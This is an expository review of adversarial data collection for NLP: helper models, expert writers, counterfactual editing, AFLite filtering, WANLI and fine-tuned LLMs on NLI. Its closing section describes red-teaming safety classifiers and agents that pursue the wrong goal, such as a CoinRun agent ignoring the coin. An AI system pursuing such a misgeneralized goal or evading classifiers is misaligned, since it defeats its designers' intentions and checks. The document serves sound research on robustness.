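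On MNLI, the search produced ten patterns. BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Most were already known, including word overlap, negation and the length of the hypothesis. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, made the odds of contradiction ten times higher, but neither model relied on it. Correlations in the dataset alone would have wrongly suggested that it was one of the models' main shortcuts.

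The results for CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, are more informative about unknown cues. The benchmark has labels for eight demographic identities, and the tool recovered six of them without using those labels. It also found three patterns the labels do not cover: derogatory language, interjections and frequent use of "you". A person still has to decide which of these are spurious, since derogatory language is often a real sign of toxicity.

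The tool can find only cues that a short rule can describe. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning, and a weak signal spread over a hundred words would be just as hard to express as a rule. They also searched a benchmark of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In one of its six parts, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the tests, and they could not tell whether surface cues were absent or their rules could not describe them.

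Ilyas and colleagues see a more basic limit. As long as a model relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation can't be both understandable and faithful to how the model works. However, a writing interface could show the people trying to fool the model any cues that a tool can describe, so they wouldn't have to perceive those cues unaided.

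## Do helper models and expert writers make better adversaries?

Expert writers and crowdworkers with a helper model fool models far more often than unassisted crowdworkers do, but there is little evidence that their questions make better training data. The most direct test is the *Models in the Loop* experiment, in which Bartolo and colleagues gave writers a helper in eighteen of twenty settings. In some of these eighteen, writers fooled the target model five times as often as writers without a helper. But training on the unassisted adversarial questions produced the highest average score on outside tests of all twenty settings.

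### A model that suggests questions

A worker reads a Wikipedia passage and highlights an answer. The worker can then press a button to have the helper, called a generative annotation assistant, suggest a question that fits the answer. The worker can accept the question, edit it, ask for another or ignore it. In the adversarial settings, the worker then sees how the target model, ELECTRA, answers. In six of these settings, the helper also suggests the answer, so a worker can finish an example by approving both.

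The helper is BART, a text-generating model of about the same age as RoBERTa. The researchers fine-tuned it to write a question from a passage and an answer, using questions that people had written. One version learned from SQuAD, another from the adversarial questions in *Beat the AI*, and a third from both. BART wrote many questions in advance, and the researchers tried three rules for choosing which ones to show:

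- Likelihood selection starts with the questions that BART rated most probable, which tend to be simple and well formed.
- Adversarial selection starts with the questions on which the target's answer overlaps least with the intended one.
- Uncertainty selection starts with the questions on which the target is least confident.

With adversarial selection, the target's answer may differ from the intended one because the question is hard or because BART wrote a bad question. The researchers expected lower-quality questions but hoped that even a flawed suggestion would give workers a useful starting point.

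Training ELECTRA on the 2,000 checked questions from each setting gave these results:

| Type of setting | Number of settings | Median seconds per question | Verified error rate | F1 on *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | Average F1 on the twelve MRQA datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no helper | 1 | 57.2 | 0.63% | 21.1 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary, suggested questions | 3 | 37.5–63.1 | 0.62–4.02% | 20.0–21.9 | 53.2–54.3 |
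| Adversarial, no helper | 1 | 61.5 | 1.86% | 26.9 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial, suggested questions | 9 | 53.6–72.1 | 2.25–6.30% | 24.1–29.8 | 54.5–58.4 |
| Adversarial, suggested questions and answers | 6 | 38.5–57.6 | 2.90–9.53% | 27.8–30.7 | 55.2–56.4 |

The paper's two headline figures, a speed-up of over 30% and a more than fivefold rise in the fooling rate, come from different settings. Likelihood selection gave the largest speed-ups (34% for ordinary writing and 37% for adversarial writing with suggested answers), while adversarial selection gave the highest fooling rates. One setting came close to both, with a 28% speed-up and a fooling rate of 9.46%, and the time per verified error there fell from 81 minutes to 11. Without suggested answers, the helper slowed adversarial writers down in six of the nine settings.

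### Did more fooling questions make better training data?

Bartolo and colleagues treated a higher verified error rate as a sign of better training data, because adversarial questions had done better than ordinary ones. Their results within the adversarial settings point the other way. Five pairs of settings differ only in whether the helper used likelihood or adversarial selection. In this table, the figure before each arrow is for likelihood selection and the one after it is for adversarial selection:

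| Helper trained on | Suggested answers | Verified error rate | Average F1 on MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | No | 2.25% → 4.66% | 57.6 → 55.0 |
| *Beat the AI* | No | 3.09% → 6.30% | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Both | No | 2.64% → 4.86% | 56.5 → 54.5 |
| *Beat the AI* | Yes | 5.63% → 9.46% | 55.9 → 55.2 |
| Both | Yes | 2.90% → 9.53% | 56.4 → 55.5 |

In all five pairs, the fooling rate rose and the MRQA score fell, by 1.3 points on average. After the researchers added 2,000 SQuAD questions to each training set, the score still fell in four of the five pairs. With only one score per setting, differences this small don't prove that adversarial selection hurts, but they give no reason to think it helps.

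With adversarial selection, 4.02% of the ordinary-writing groups' questions fooled the target, even though the workers weren't trying to fool it. That is more than twice the rate of the unassisted adversarial group, but the model trained on these questions scored only 54.3 on MRQA, compared with 58.8 for the unassisted adversarial group. As in the comparison without helpers, most of the benefit of trying to fool the target probably came from questions that failed to do so. A helper may reduce that benefit, because people can approve its suggestions instead of thinking of their own questions.

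The helper's training data made a clear difference. Without suggested answers, models trained on questions written with the *Beat the AI* helper had an average F1 of 36.4 on the *Beat the AI* questions written against BERT, compared with 29.6 for the SQuAD helper and 34.2 for no helper. The ranking was the same on DROP, another adversarial dataset, with scores of 47.3, 39.2 and 43.4 respectively. The *Beat the AI* helper also produced the largest gains over unassisted adversarial writing, 6.1 points on the questions written against BERT and 3.8 on those written against RoBERTa. It had been trained on 30,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions, and the new data apparently picked up some of their style. Bartolo and colleagues likewise concluded that the best helper depends on what the model will be tested on.

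Some helpers only need to carry out what a writer wants. But when the goal is to improve a model, Tongshuang Wu argued in a keynote abstract in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), a helper may have to compete with the writer's biases, which requires choosing its suggestions carefully.

### Adversarial questions without writers

The helper grew out of an earlier project in which BART wrote a whole training set. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, used the following steps:

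1. Take a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Use a trained network to mark the spans that could be answers.
3. Have BART write a question for each span, after fine-tuning it on 10,000 SQuAD questions and the *Beat the AI* questions.
4. Have six copies of a question-answering model answer each question. If at least five give the intended answer, keep the example. If at least two agree on a different answer, use theirs instead. If no two agree, discard the example.

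The researchers trained RoBERTa on about 315,000 of these questions and then on the human-written ones. To find out whether this made it harder to fool, they randomly assigned crowdworkers to attack one of four models without telling them which. Workers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each error that an expert confirmed. The researchers calculated a fooling rate for each worker and averaged the rates, so that a few prolific workers could not dominate the result:

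| Training data | F1 on *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | How often people fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and *Beat the AI* | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus 315,000 synthetic questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus another 1.5 million from other passages | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The human-written adversarial questions doubled the F1 score but made the model only slightly harder to fool. The synthetic ones added five points of F1 but halved the fooling rate. A model's score on old adversarial questions therefore poorly predicts how well it will withstand new attacks.

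The synthetic data also raised scores on nine of the twelve MRQA datasets. The model with the extra 1.5 million questions was easier to fool than the one without them, but slightly more accurate on the six datasets that MRQA had used for training (66.9 versus 66.3).

The last step of the pipeline limits what synthetic questions can teach. If all six models get a question wrong in different ways, the pipeline discards it, and if two make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the label. The method probably works by providing a lot of practice on questions that current models can mostly answer, not by finding new weaknesses. It also depends on human writing. RoBERTa scored 44.1 on the questions written against BERT after training on 88,000 synthetic questions and no human-written ones, compared with 65.3 after training on the human-written data. Better filtering and more questions raised the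 synthetic score to 58.7. *Models in the Loop* gives the limited variety of purely synthetic examples as a reason for bringing people back in.

Language models have since done more of the writing, as in *WANLI* and, in 2026, *UNMASK*. Current models can surely write better questions than BART could. But if researchers choose suggestions for fooling a particular target model, they will probably still get more examples of that model's weaknesses, which may not be better training data.

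### Trivia experts who saw what drove the answer

Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, recruited writers from Quizbowl, a quiz competition for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that runs from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had influenced it most. For a neural network, the importance of word *i* was

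(∂*f* / ∂**v**ᵢ) · **v**ᵢ

where *f* is the model's output and **v**ᵢ is the list of numbers that represents the word. This approximates how much the output would change if the word were missing.

In one example, a writer began a question about Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly at once. The writer noticed that Pohl's name was on Brahms's Wikipedia page and replaced the name in the question with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna, after which the model incorrectly answered Chopin.

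For the project, 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. These were no harder for people than usual, whereas the *Beat the AI* questions became harder for people as the target became stronger. In a test with 60 adversarial and 60 ordinary questions, experienced players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, and they answered the adversarial ones earlier. The leading Quizbowl system, which had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, lost 300–30 to a comparable team on adversarial ones.

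Questions written against a search-based system also fooled neural networks, lowering the accuracy of one that nobody had targeted from 54.1% to 32.4%. But questions written against a neural network hardly affected the search-based system.

The study had no group of experts who wrote without highlighting, so it is unclear how much the highlighting contributed. Several writers said the most useful feature was seeing which of their clues were overused. Spotting overused clues is easier than discovering an unknown cue, because these writers knew the subject and only had to learn which facts the model recognised. Even so, one writer kept editing the highlighted words in a question and never fooled the neural network. The project built a test set, so it provides little evidence on whether expert questions make good training data.

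### Linguists at the 2022 shared task

A workshop competition in 2022 asked each team to write 100 questions that would fool the best question-answering model on Dynabench. The model stayed the same throughout, so teams could practise on it beforehand (DADC Workshop, *The DADC Shared Task*, 2022). An expert then checked the questions, and the rules excluded any that had several valid answers, required specialist knowledge or asked about the structure of the passage. The winning team used a systematic approach based on linguistics and reported a model error rate of 62%.

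*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan, 2022) describes the experience of another team, whose three members all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. By their own count, before the expert's check, 45 questions fooled the model and 43 did not. In ten more cases the model was wrong but Dynabench counted it as right, and two apparent successes were the team's mistakes.

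These rates are far above the 1.86% of unassisted crowdworkers, but the linguists spent far more time per question. A linguist working alone took about 11 minutes per question, while a crowdworker took one. Linguists working alone needed about 26 minutes per success, pairs needed 46 minutes of combined work, and groups of three needed 74. Crowdworkers needed 81 minutes per success without a helper model and 11 with the most efficient one. The comparison is rough, since the passages and checks differed and the linguists could skip passages that looked unpromising.

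The ten missed errors came mainly from the 40% word-overlap rule, which Dynabench shared with *Beat the AI*. In *Task 1 false positives*, a post to the workshop's mailing list, Romero (2022) gave the example of a producer working on a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model gave only the original title, but its answer shared enough words to pass. An organiser agreed that this was a real error and told teams to flag such cases.

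The team also exploited the model's preference for short answers, for example by asking for the "full location" of a plot. They recommended keeping a list of successful tricks and building it into future writing tools. That would probably raise fooling rates, but it would also encourage many writers to repeat the same tricks.

Romero Diaz and colleagues worried about the quality of their own questions. Many of the successful ones relied on tangled grammar, such as one that begins "Despite knowledge of which fact does Buffy still allow herself to pass". They doubted that such questions would help with real use and suggested that writing tools should score naturalness. The competition also had a track for training data, where each team submitted 10,000 examples. The organisers ranked these by how well models trained on them answered the questions from the first track, so the ranking could not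 show whether the data helped with ordinary questions.

### Editing a sentence instead of starting from nothing

A simpler way to help writers is to give them a real sentence to edit. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) tested this in small pilot rounds of Dynabench's sentiment task, which used positive, negative and neutral labels. Sentences that crowdworkers edited from Yelp reviews were longer and used a larger vocabulary than those written from scratch, and were closer to ordinary review sentences on both measures. Some workers made only small changes and others kept little of the original, but almost nobody ignored it completely.

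Workers who wrote from scratch repeated themselves more. Many found that they could fool the model by reporting someone else's opinion and then rejecting it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". Dozens of sentences used this trick. The researchers therefore stopped asking workers to write from scratch, marked those sentences in the training data and kept them out of the test set.

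Writers who edited sentences still found other shortcuts to the bonus. A common one was to mix praise and criticism, because the model had no "mixed" label and so could not give the answer that people preferred. Mixed sentences made up 18% of the training data from this round, compared with 4% in an earlier round of unedited review sentences. Overall, workers fooled the model about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues chose editing for how the sentences read, rather than for how well models trained on them performed. Their results therefore support editing as a way to get more natural examples, but don't show whether it makes better training data.

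## How does it compare with other ways of avoiding artifacts?

At least one other way of weakening artifacts has produced better training data than a large adversarial dataset. RoBERTa was more accurate on outside tests after training on *WANLI*, which GPT-3 and crowdworkers produced together, than after training on the adversarial dataset ANLI. Filtering the predictable examples out of SNLI also improved accuracy on some outside tests, and it required no new examples. Other methods, such as editing examples or giving writers expert feedback, weakened artifacts but mostly failed to make models more accurate on such tests. This matters for adversarial collection too, because the case for it assumes that removing artifacts helps models generalize.

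### Editing examples to change the label

In counterfactual editing, people change an existing example just enough to give it a different label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed a "worst ever" scene to a "wildest ever" one and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

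Suppose the word "horror" appears in 100 reviews, 80 of them negative, and editors rewrite each review to reverse its verdict. They have no reason to remove "horror", so it appears in 80 positive copies and 20 negative ones. The combined data then contains it in 100 reviews with each label, and it no longer predicts the label. The same happens with any cue that editors leave alone. If a share *a* of the originals containing the cue have one label, a share 1 − *a* of the copies have that label, and the combined share is (*a* + (1 − *a*)) / 2, or one half.

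Editing works even if editors don't notice the cue, which is an advantage over trying to fool a model. Balancing a 99% cue in 1,000 examples took 98,000 blind attempts in the earlier calculation, whereas editing each example once would take only 1,000 edits. But editing doesn't help with cues in the words that editors change, and it can add new cues. BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time.

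For NLI, workers edited SNLI pairs, changing only the premise in one version and only the hypothesis in another, so each original hypothesis appeared with three premises, one for each label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but 44.0% when the 8,300 included edited pairs.

Edited data also helped on outside tests of sentiment. BERT trained on 3,400 original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on 3,400 originals. It gained about four points each on tweets and Yelp reviews. For NLI, however, the researchers tested only on SNLI and on other edited pairs. BERT's accuracy on pairs with edited premises rose from 44.6% to 64.6%, but those pairs came from the same procedure as the training data, which is also true of ANLI's test set.

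Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing test by training RoBERTa on the same 8,300 augmented examples and on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples. Training on the augmented data gave no better results on MNLI. On a stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, it gave worse results than training on the 1,700 unedited originals alone. The researchers suspected that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction, which is plausible because adding or removing a "no" is an easy way to change a label.

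The edited set was also less varied, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary data. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes to sentiment examples, and in some settings the new examples were better training data than people's minimal edits. This fits the idea that small edits add too little variety.

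Editing was also slow. Workers spent about four minutes on each NLI edit, while the professional writers in the study by Bowman and colleagues wrote three new hypotheses in three to four minutes.

### Filtering out predictable examples

Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a model finds easy. The AFLite algorithm, introduced with *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of pronoun puzzles, does this in several steps:

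1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small sample of the data, then discard the sample. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random. Train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many different splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. An example that the classifiers got right 36 times out of 40 scores 0.9.
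4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

The assumption is that a linear classifier this simple can only be exploiting superficial patterns. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, used AFLite to cut SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. They then compared RoBERTa models trained on the full set, the filtered set and a random sample of the same size. The HANS scores are for non-entailments, where the shortcuts give the wrong answer:

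| Test | Full SNLI | Random sample | AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, hypothesis reuses the premise's words | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, hypothesis is an unbroken string from the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, hypothesis is a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Diagnostics, world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress tests, antonyms and numbers | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
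| Stress tests, spelling errors | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Models trained on the filtered set did much better on HANS, although the scores in the third row varied widely between runs. On the other tests, their scores were close to those of models trained on the full set. Filtering also helped when combined with adversarial data. RoBERTa models trained first on SNLI and then on ANLI scored 65.1% on ANLI's first round if the SNLI data was filtered and 58.5% if it was not. Filtering raised scores on the later rounds by 0.8 and 2.7 points.

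Filtering removes two-thirds of the dataset, which can hurt performance on some tasks. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet down to 40% of its photos and tested on ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that image classifiers find hard. The best model scored 20.6% after training on all the ImageNet photos, 10.4% after training on the filtered 40%, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%.

Filtering can also concentrate mislabeled examples, because a classifier rarely predicts the wrong label and so these examples look hard. On a more strictly filtered version of SNLI with 92,000 training examples, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, though some of that drop may come from losing easy examples. More fundamentally, AFLite can only keep counterexamples that somebody has already written, whereas people trying to fool a model can write new ones.

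A gentler alternative keeps every example but gives less weight to those that a hypothesis-only model can easily classify. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* reports that this lowered a measure of agreement with the hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0% without reducing accuracy on SNLI. But the method addresses only cues in the hypothesis.

### Letting a language model write and people check

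*WANLI* starts from MNLI and uses a model to decide what kind of examples to add, but nobody tries to fool that model:

1. The researchers trained RoBERTa on MNLI and recorded its confidence in each correct label after every pass through the data. They called examples "ambiguous" if this confidence fluctuated a lot, and took the most ambiguous quarter.
2. For each of these, they found four other examples with the same label that RoBERTa represented in a similar way. The five often required the same kind of reasoning.
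3. They showed the five to GPT-3 and had it write new ones. From a group about complementary percentages, GPT-3 produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."
4. They kept the half of the new examples on which RoBERTa's predictions had changed most over the course of its training.
5. Two crowdworkers labelled each example and could revise or discard it. Only 3.5% of the final examples were revised. In pilots, workers who revised more freely often brought back the familiar artifacts.

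The paper compares RoBERTa models trained on this data, on MNLI and on ANLI. Diagnostics is an expert-written set covering many kinds of inference, and BIG-Bench combines four smaller entailment tests:

| Training data | Examples | Diagnostics | HANS | BIG-Bench | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 393,000 | 68.5% | 78.1% | 64.7% | 32.4% |
| MNLI and ANLI | 556,000 | 66.8% | 77.9% | 71.1% | 53.8% |
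| ANLI | 163,000 | 65.7% | 80.6% | 77.1% | 55.2% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 72.7% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 41.1% |
| ANLI and WANLI | 266,000 | 72.8% | 88.6% | 84.9% | 56.6% |

ANLI was better training data than MNLI for HANS and BIG-Bench, but worse for Diagnostics. WANLI beat both on all three, with the fewest examples. Training on WANLI instead of MNLI also raised accuracy on ANLI by almost nine points, although training on ANLI itself raised it more. Training on ANLI and WANLI together gave nearly the best result on every test, so the two kinds of data can complement each other.

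These results are strong evidence that WANLI is the better training set for such tests, but weaker evidence that its method is better. ANLI's premises are long passages, while WANLI's are mostly single sentences like those in HANS, so part of WANLI's lead may come from having premises closer in length to the tests. The two projects also used different source texts and workers. The researchers did not test each part of the WANLI procedure separately because they considered it too expensive to collect a new dataset each time.

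### Giving ordinary writers better guidance

Researchers can also change how people write without involving a model at all. Bowman and colleagues compared their two ordinary NLI datasets, based on sentences and paragraphs, with three others. In two of these, the writing boxes already contained text to edit, either the premise itself or a similar sentence. In the third, writers had to produce a hypothesis that was true of one premise but not of a similar one, or the reverse. Each dataset had 8,500 examples. The Diagnostics column is a correlation on which 100 is perfect, and the last column is the average on SuperGLUE after further training on its tasks:

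| Writing procedure | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Diagnostics | RoBERTa, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, single sentence | 57.9% | 40.5 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary, paragraph | 48.3% | 31.7 | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 35.5 | 69.6 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1% | 33.9 | 70.3 |

The data with the strongest artifacts gave the best results on both outside measures. The contrasting-premises data, which had only two labels, scored 69.2 on SuperGLUE. XLNet also did best with the ordinary single-sentence data. These results are more convincing because many writers used several procedures in turn and had received more feedback by the time they reached the new ones.

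Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing multiple-choice reading questions. One group just wrote questions, and another also had to justify them. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback from experts in one group and mainly from fellow workers in the other. Only the better writers in these two groups advanced.

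Expert feedback worked best. On questions whose answers everyone agreed on, RoBERTa scored 13.9 points below people in the expert-feedback group, compared with 7.0 points below in the ordinary group. A model that saw the passage and the answer choices but not the question scored 52.0% on the expert-feedback group's questions and 69.9% on the ordinary group's. Guessing would give 25%. Asking for justifications didn't make questions harder, and about half of the justifications were copies or near-copies of others. But when the researchers trained RoBERTa on each group's questions and tested it on the others', no group's data was clearly better. With about 1,500 questions per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

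The randomized comparisons of adversarial and ordinary writing had no group with better incentives but no model, and this result partly fills that gap. Careful selection and feedback alone can produce harder questions with fewer artifacts. These questions cost $3.76 each, not counting the experts' time, compared with $1.75 for ordinary ones.

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021), linguists took the model's place. They studied the examples after each of five rounds, banned the words that best predicted each label, and paid small bonuses for challenges such as writing a hypothesis that shared no content words with the premise. A second group of writers could also chat with the linguists, and a third wrote ordinary examples.

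Hypothesis-only accuracy grew more slowly in the two groups with linguists than in the ordinary group. Accuracy on two types of HANS non-entailments improved after the linguists introduced challenges about word overlap, but the difference was statistically significant only for models that had already trained on MNLI. The three groups' data gave similar results on MNLI's unfamiliar genres and on ANLI. The linguists' work raised the cost per example by 31%, and adding the chat raised it by 59% without any measurable benefit.

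### Why fewer artifacts may not help

The edited SNLI data, Bowman's new procedures, expert feedback and the linguists all reduced at least one measure of artifacts, but none clearly improved general accuracy on outside tests. A low artifact score therefore doesn't reliably show that a dataset is good for training.

One reason is that removing artifacts can make a dataset worse in other ways. Counterfactual editing made SNLI less varied, and Bowman and colleagues suggested that open-ended writing encourages creativity that is worth the artifacts it brings. WANLI, by contrast, added new and varied sentences. AFLite started with half a million examples, so it could discard most of them and still leave a large dataset.

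The tests can also hide an improvement. MNLI has many of the same artifacts as other crowdsourced NLI data, so a model that ignores them loses an easy source of correct answers. In Bowman's experiment, a hypothesis-only model scored 52.2% on MNLI when trained on the ordinary data and 39.4% when trained on the data with edited premises. But shared artifacts are a less likely explanation for the results on SuperGLUE or the expert-written Diagnostics set, where models trained on ordinary data also did better.

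Finally, each method weakened only certain cues, and models may have relied on others instead. The linguists' data helped only on the HANS cases that resembled their challenges, much as ANLI helped RoBERTa with numbers but not with negation. A method that fixes known weaknesses one at a time may need to fix many before general accuracy improves noticeably.

### What larger models have changed

By 2025, training a large language model on ordinary NLI data could make it worse at difficult NLI. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned three commercial models, since superseded, on 10,000 SNLI examples. Two of them, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were also tested without fine-tuning. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models with older ones trained on all of SNLI. The harder outside tests include ANLI and WANLI,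 and the easier ones include MNLI:

| Model | SNLI | Harder outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, all of SNLI | 92.6% | 42.6% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no fine-tuning | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, 10,000 SNLI examples | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no fine-tuning | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 10,000 SNLI examples | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

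In 2019, researchers had to choose which NLI data to train a model on. With these newer models, they could also skip NLI training, which worked better on difficult examples than training on SNLI. Any new training data now also has to improve on no NLI training.

The same study tested an automated version of collecting a model's errors. The researchers replaced up to 15% of the training examples with others from SNLI that GPT-4o-mini got wrong, and accuracy on the harder tests didn't improve. They inspected 50 of these examples and judged 54% to be mislabelled, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI examples. Choosing examples on which the model was uncertain instead raised accuracy by about 1.5 points, and only 24% of the inspected examples had wrong labels. This supports the suspicion that bad labels are a large part of why fooling-only data performs poorly.

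Language models can also write the new examples, but their examples have artifacts too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that a BERT model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on NLI data written by GPT-4. GPT-4 had apparently repeated the crowdworkers' patterns, and more predictably. Stacey and colleagues found that simple generated examples helped on the easier tests but not the harder ones. When they asked for longer premises and hypotheses that drew on several parts of the premise, accuracy on the harder tests rose by 1.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini.

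Larger models still use the old cues. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, researchers deleted the nouns from NLI examples, which should make many of them impossible to solve. Models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whatever their size. Deleting nouns may hurt accuracy more on ANLI, where the answer often depends on a name or date. But the researchers also wrote 368 new examples that no model could have seen in training, and all eight language models tested kept more of their accuracy on those written in MNLI's style than on those without its cues. It is still unclear whether models that reason before answering generally show the same contrast between MNLI and ANLI.

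## Does it make safety classifiers and chatbots more robust?

Training on human attacks makes safety classifiers harder to fool with similar attacks, but there is much less evidence that it protects them against new kinds. In three studies published between 2019 and 2022, people found classifiers for offensive messages, hate speech and descriptions of injuries harder to fool after retraining. In the study of offensive messages, however, people succeeded more often again as soon as they could attack in a new way, and the retrained classifier raised more false alarms. The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Training on data from a competition run by Amazon improved a small language model's scores on two security benchmarks, but the study did not compare this with training on ordinary data.

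### Models that behave well for the wrong reason

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. They became interested in adversarial examples because a system can behave perfectly in training while pursuing a different goal.

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right rather than to get the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

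The NLI models that failed on HANS had a similar problem, because word overlap and entailment nearly always occurred together in their training data. Langosco and colleagues draw the same comparison with models that rely on unreliable features. They argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one.

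A few training cases that separate the two goals can make a large difference. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of each level learned to find them throughout the level. But a small change in training isn't always enough. In a maze game, Langosco's agents kept heading for the corner where the cheese had usually been until the researchers spread it over quite a large area.

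In these experiments, the researchers already knew which two goals the agent might confuse. An adversary could in principle find the separating cases without that knowledge, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when this succeeds. Their measure is regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have earned in a situation θ and the reward it did earn with its policy π (its rule for choosing actions):

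G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected reward, and the maximum is over all possible policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes average reward over a fixed set of situations. The alternative is to have an adversary pick the situations where the agent's regret is greatest, and to train the agent to minimize that regret.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in only 1% of the training mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may produce this agent. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the mazes the agent meets later, and the agent loses 0.5 in each of them by going to the corner, its average loss is 0.45. An agent trained against the adversary to the same tolerance would lose at most 0.02 on any mixture of mazes, because the adversary would have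 found any mixture on which it lost more.

This guarantee requires an adversary that can produce every situation that matters and a reward that is correct in all of them. Human adversarial collection has the same two requirements, and people meet neither fully because they cannot perceive some cues and they mislabel some examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used algorithms that generated mazes as the adversaries in their experiments. Training against them reduced goal misgeneralization compared with ordinary training but did not always prevent it.

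### Average and worst-case performance

Average performance is how well a system does across typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the input it handles worst. A system can have excellent average performance and still fail disastrously on one rare input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a research agenda, calls such failures particularly concerning. It adopts the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's standard that a model should earn a high reward on average and always behave acceptably.

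Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) made this standard measurable in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They considered tasks that have both an ordinary performance measure and a definition of catastrophic failure, which the system must avoid entirely once it is in use. They assumed that people can recognise a catastrophe but can check only tens of thousands of outputs in training, while a deployed system might produce hundreds of millions. Because random tests seldom reveal very rare failures, they proposed measuring how often a model fails on examples written to fool it, and how long people need to find a new failure.

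### Offensive messages

The earliest of the three classifier studies has the best comparison with ordinary data. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with a stranger but that the classifier would mark as safe. After each of three rounds, they retrained the classifier on the 1,000 new messages. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages under the same instructions but with no model to fool.

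The table gives F1 scores for offensive messages after training on all three rounds. For classifiers, F1 combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the model flags):

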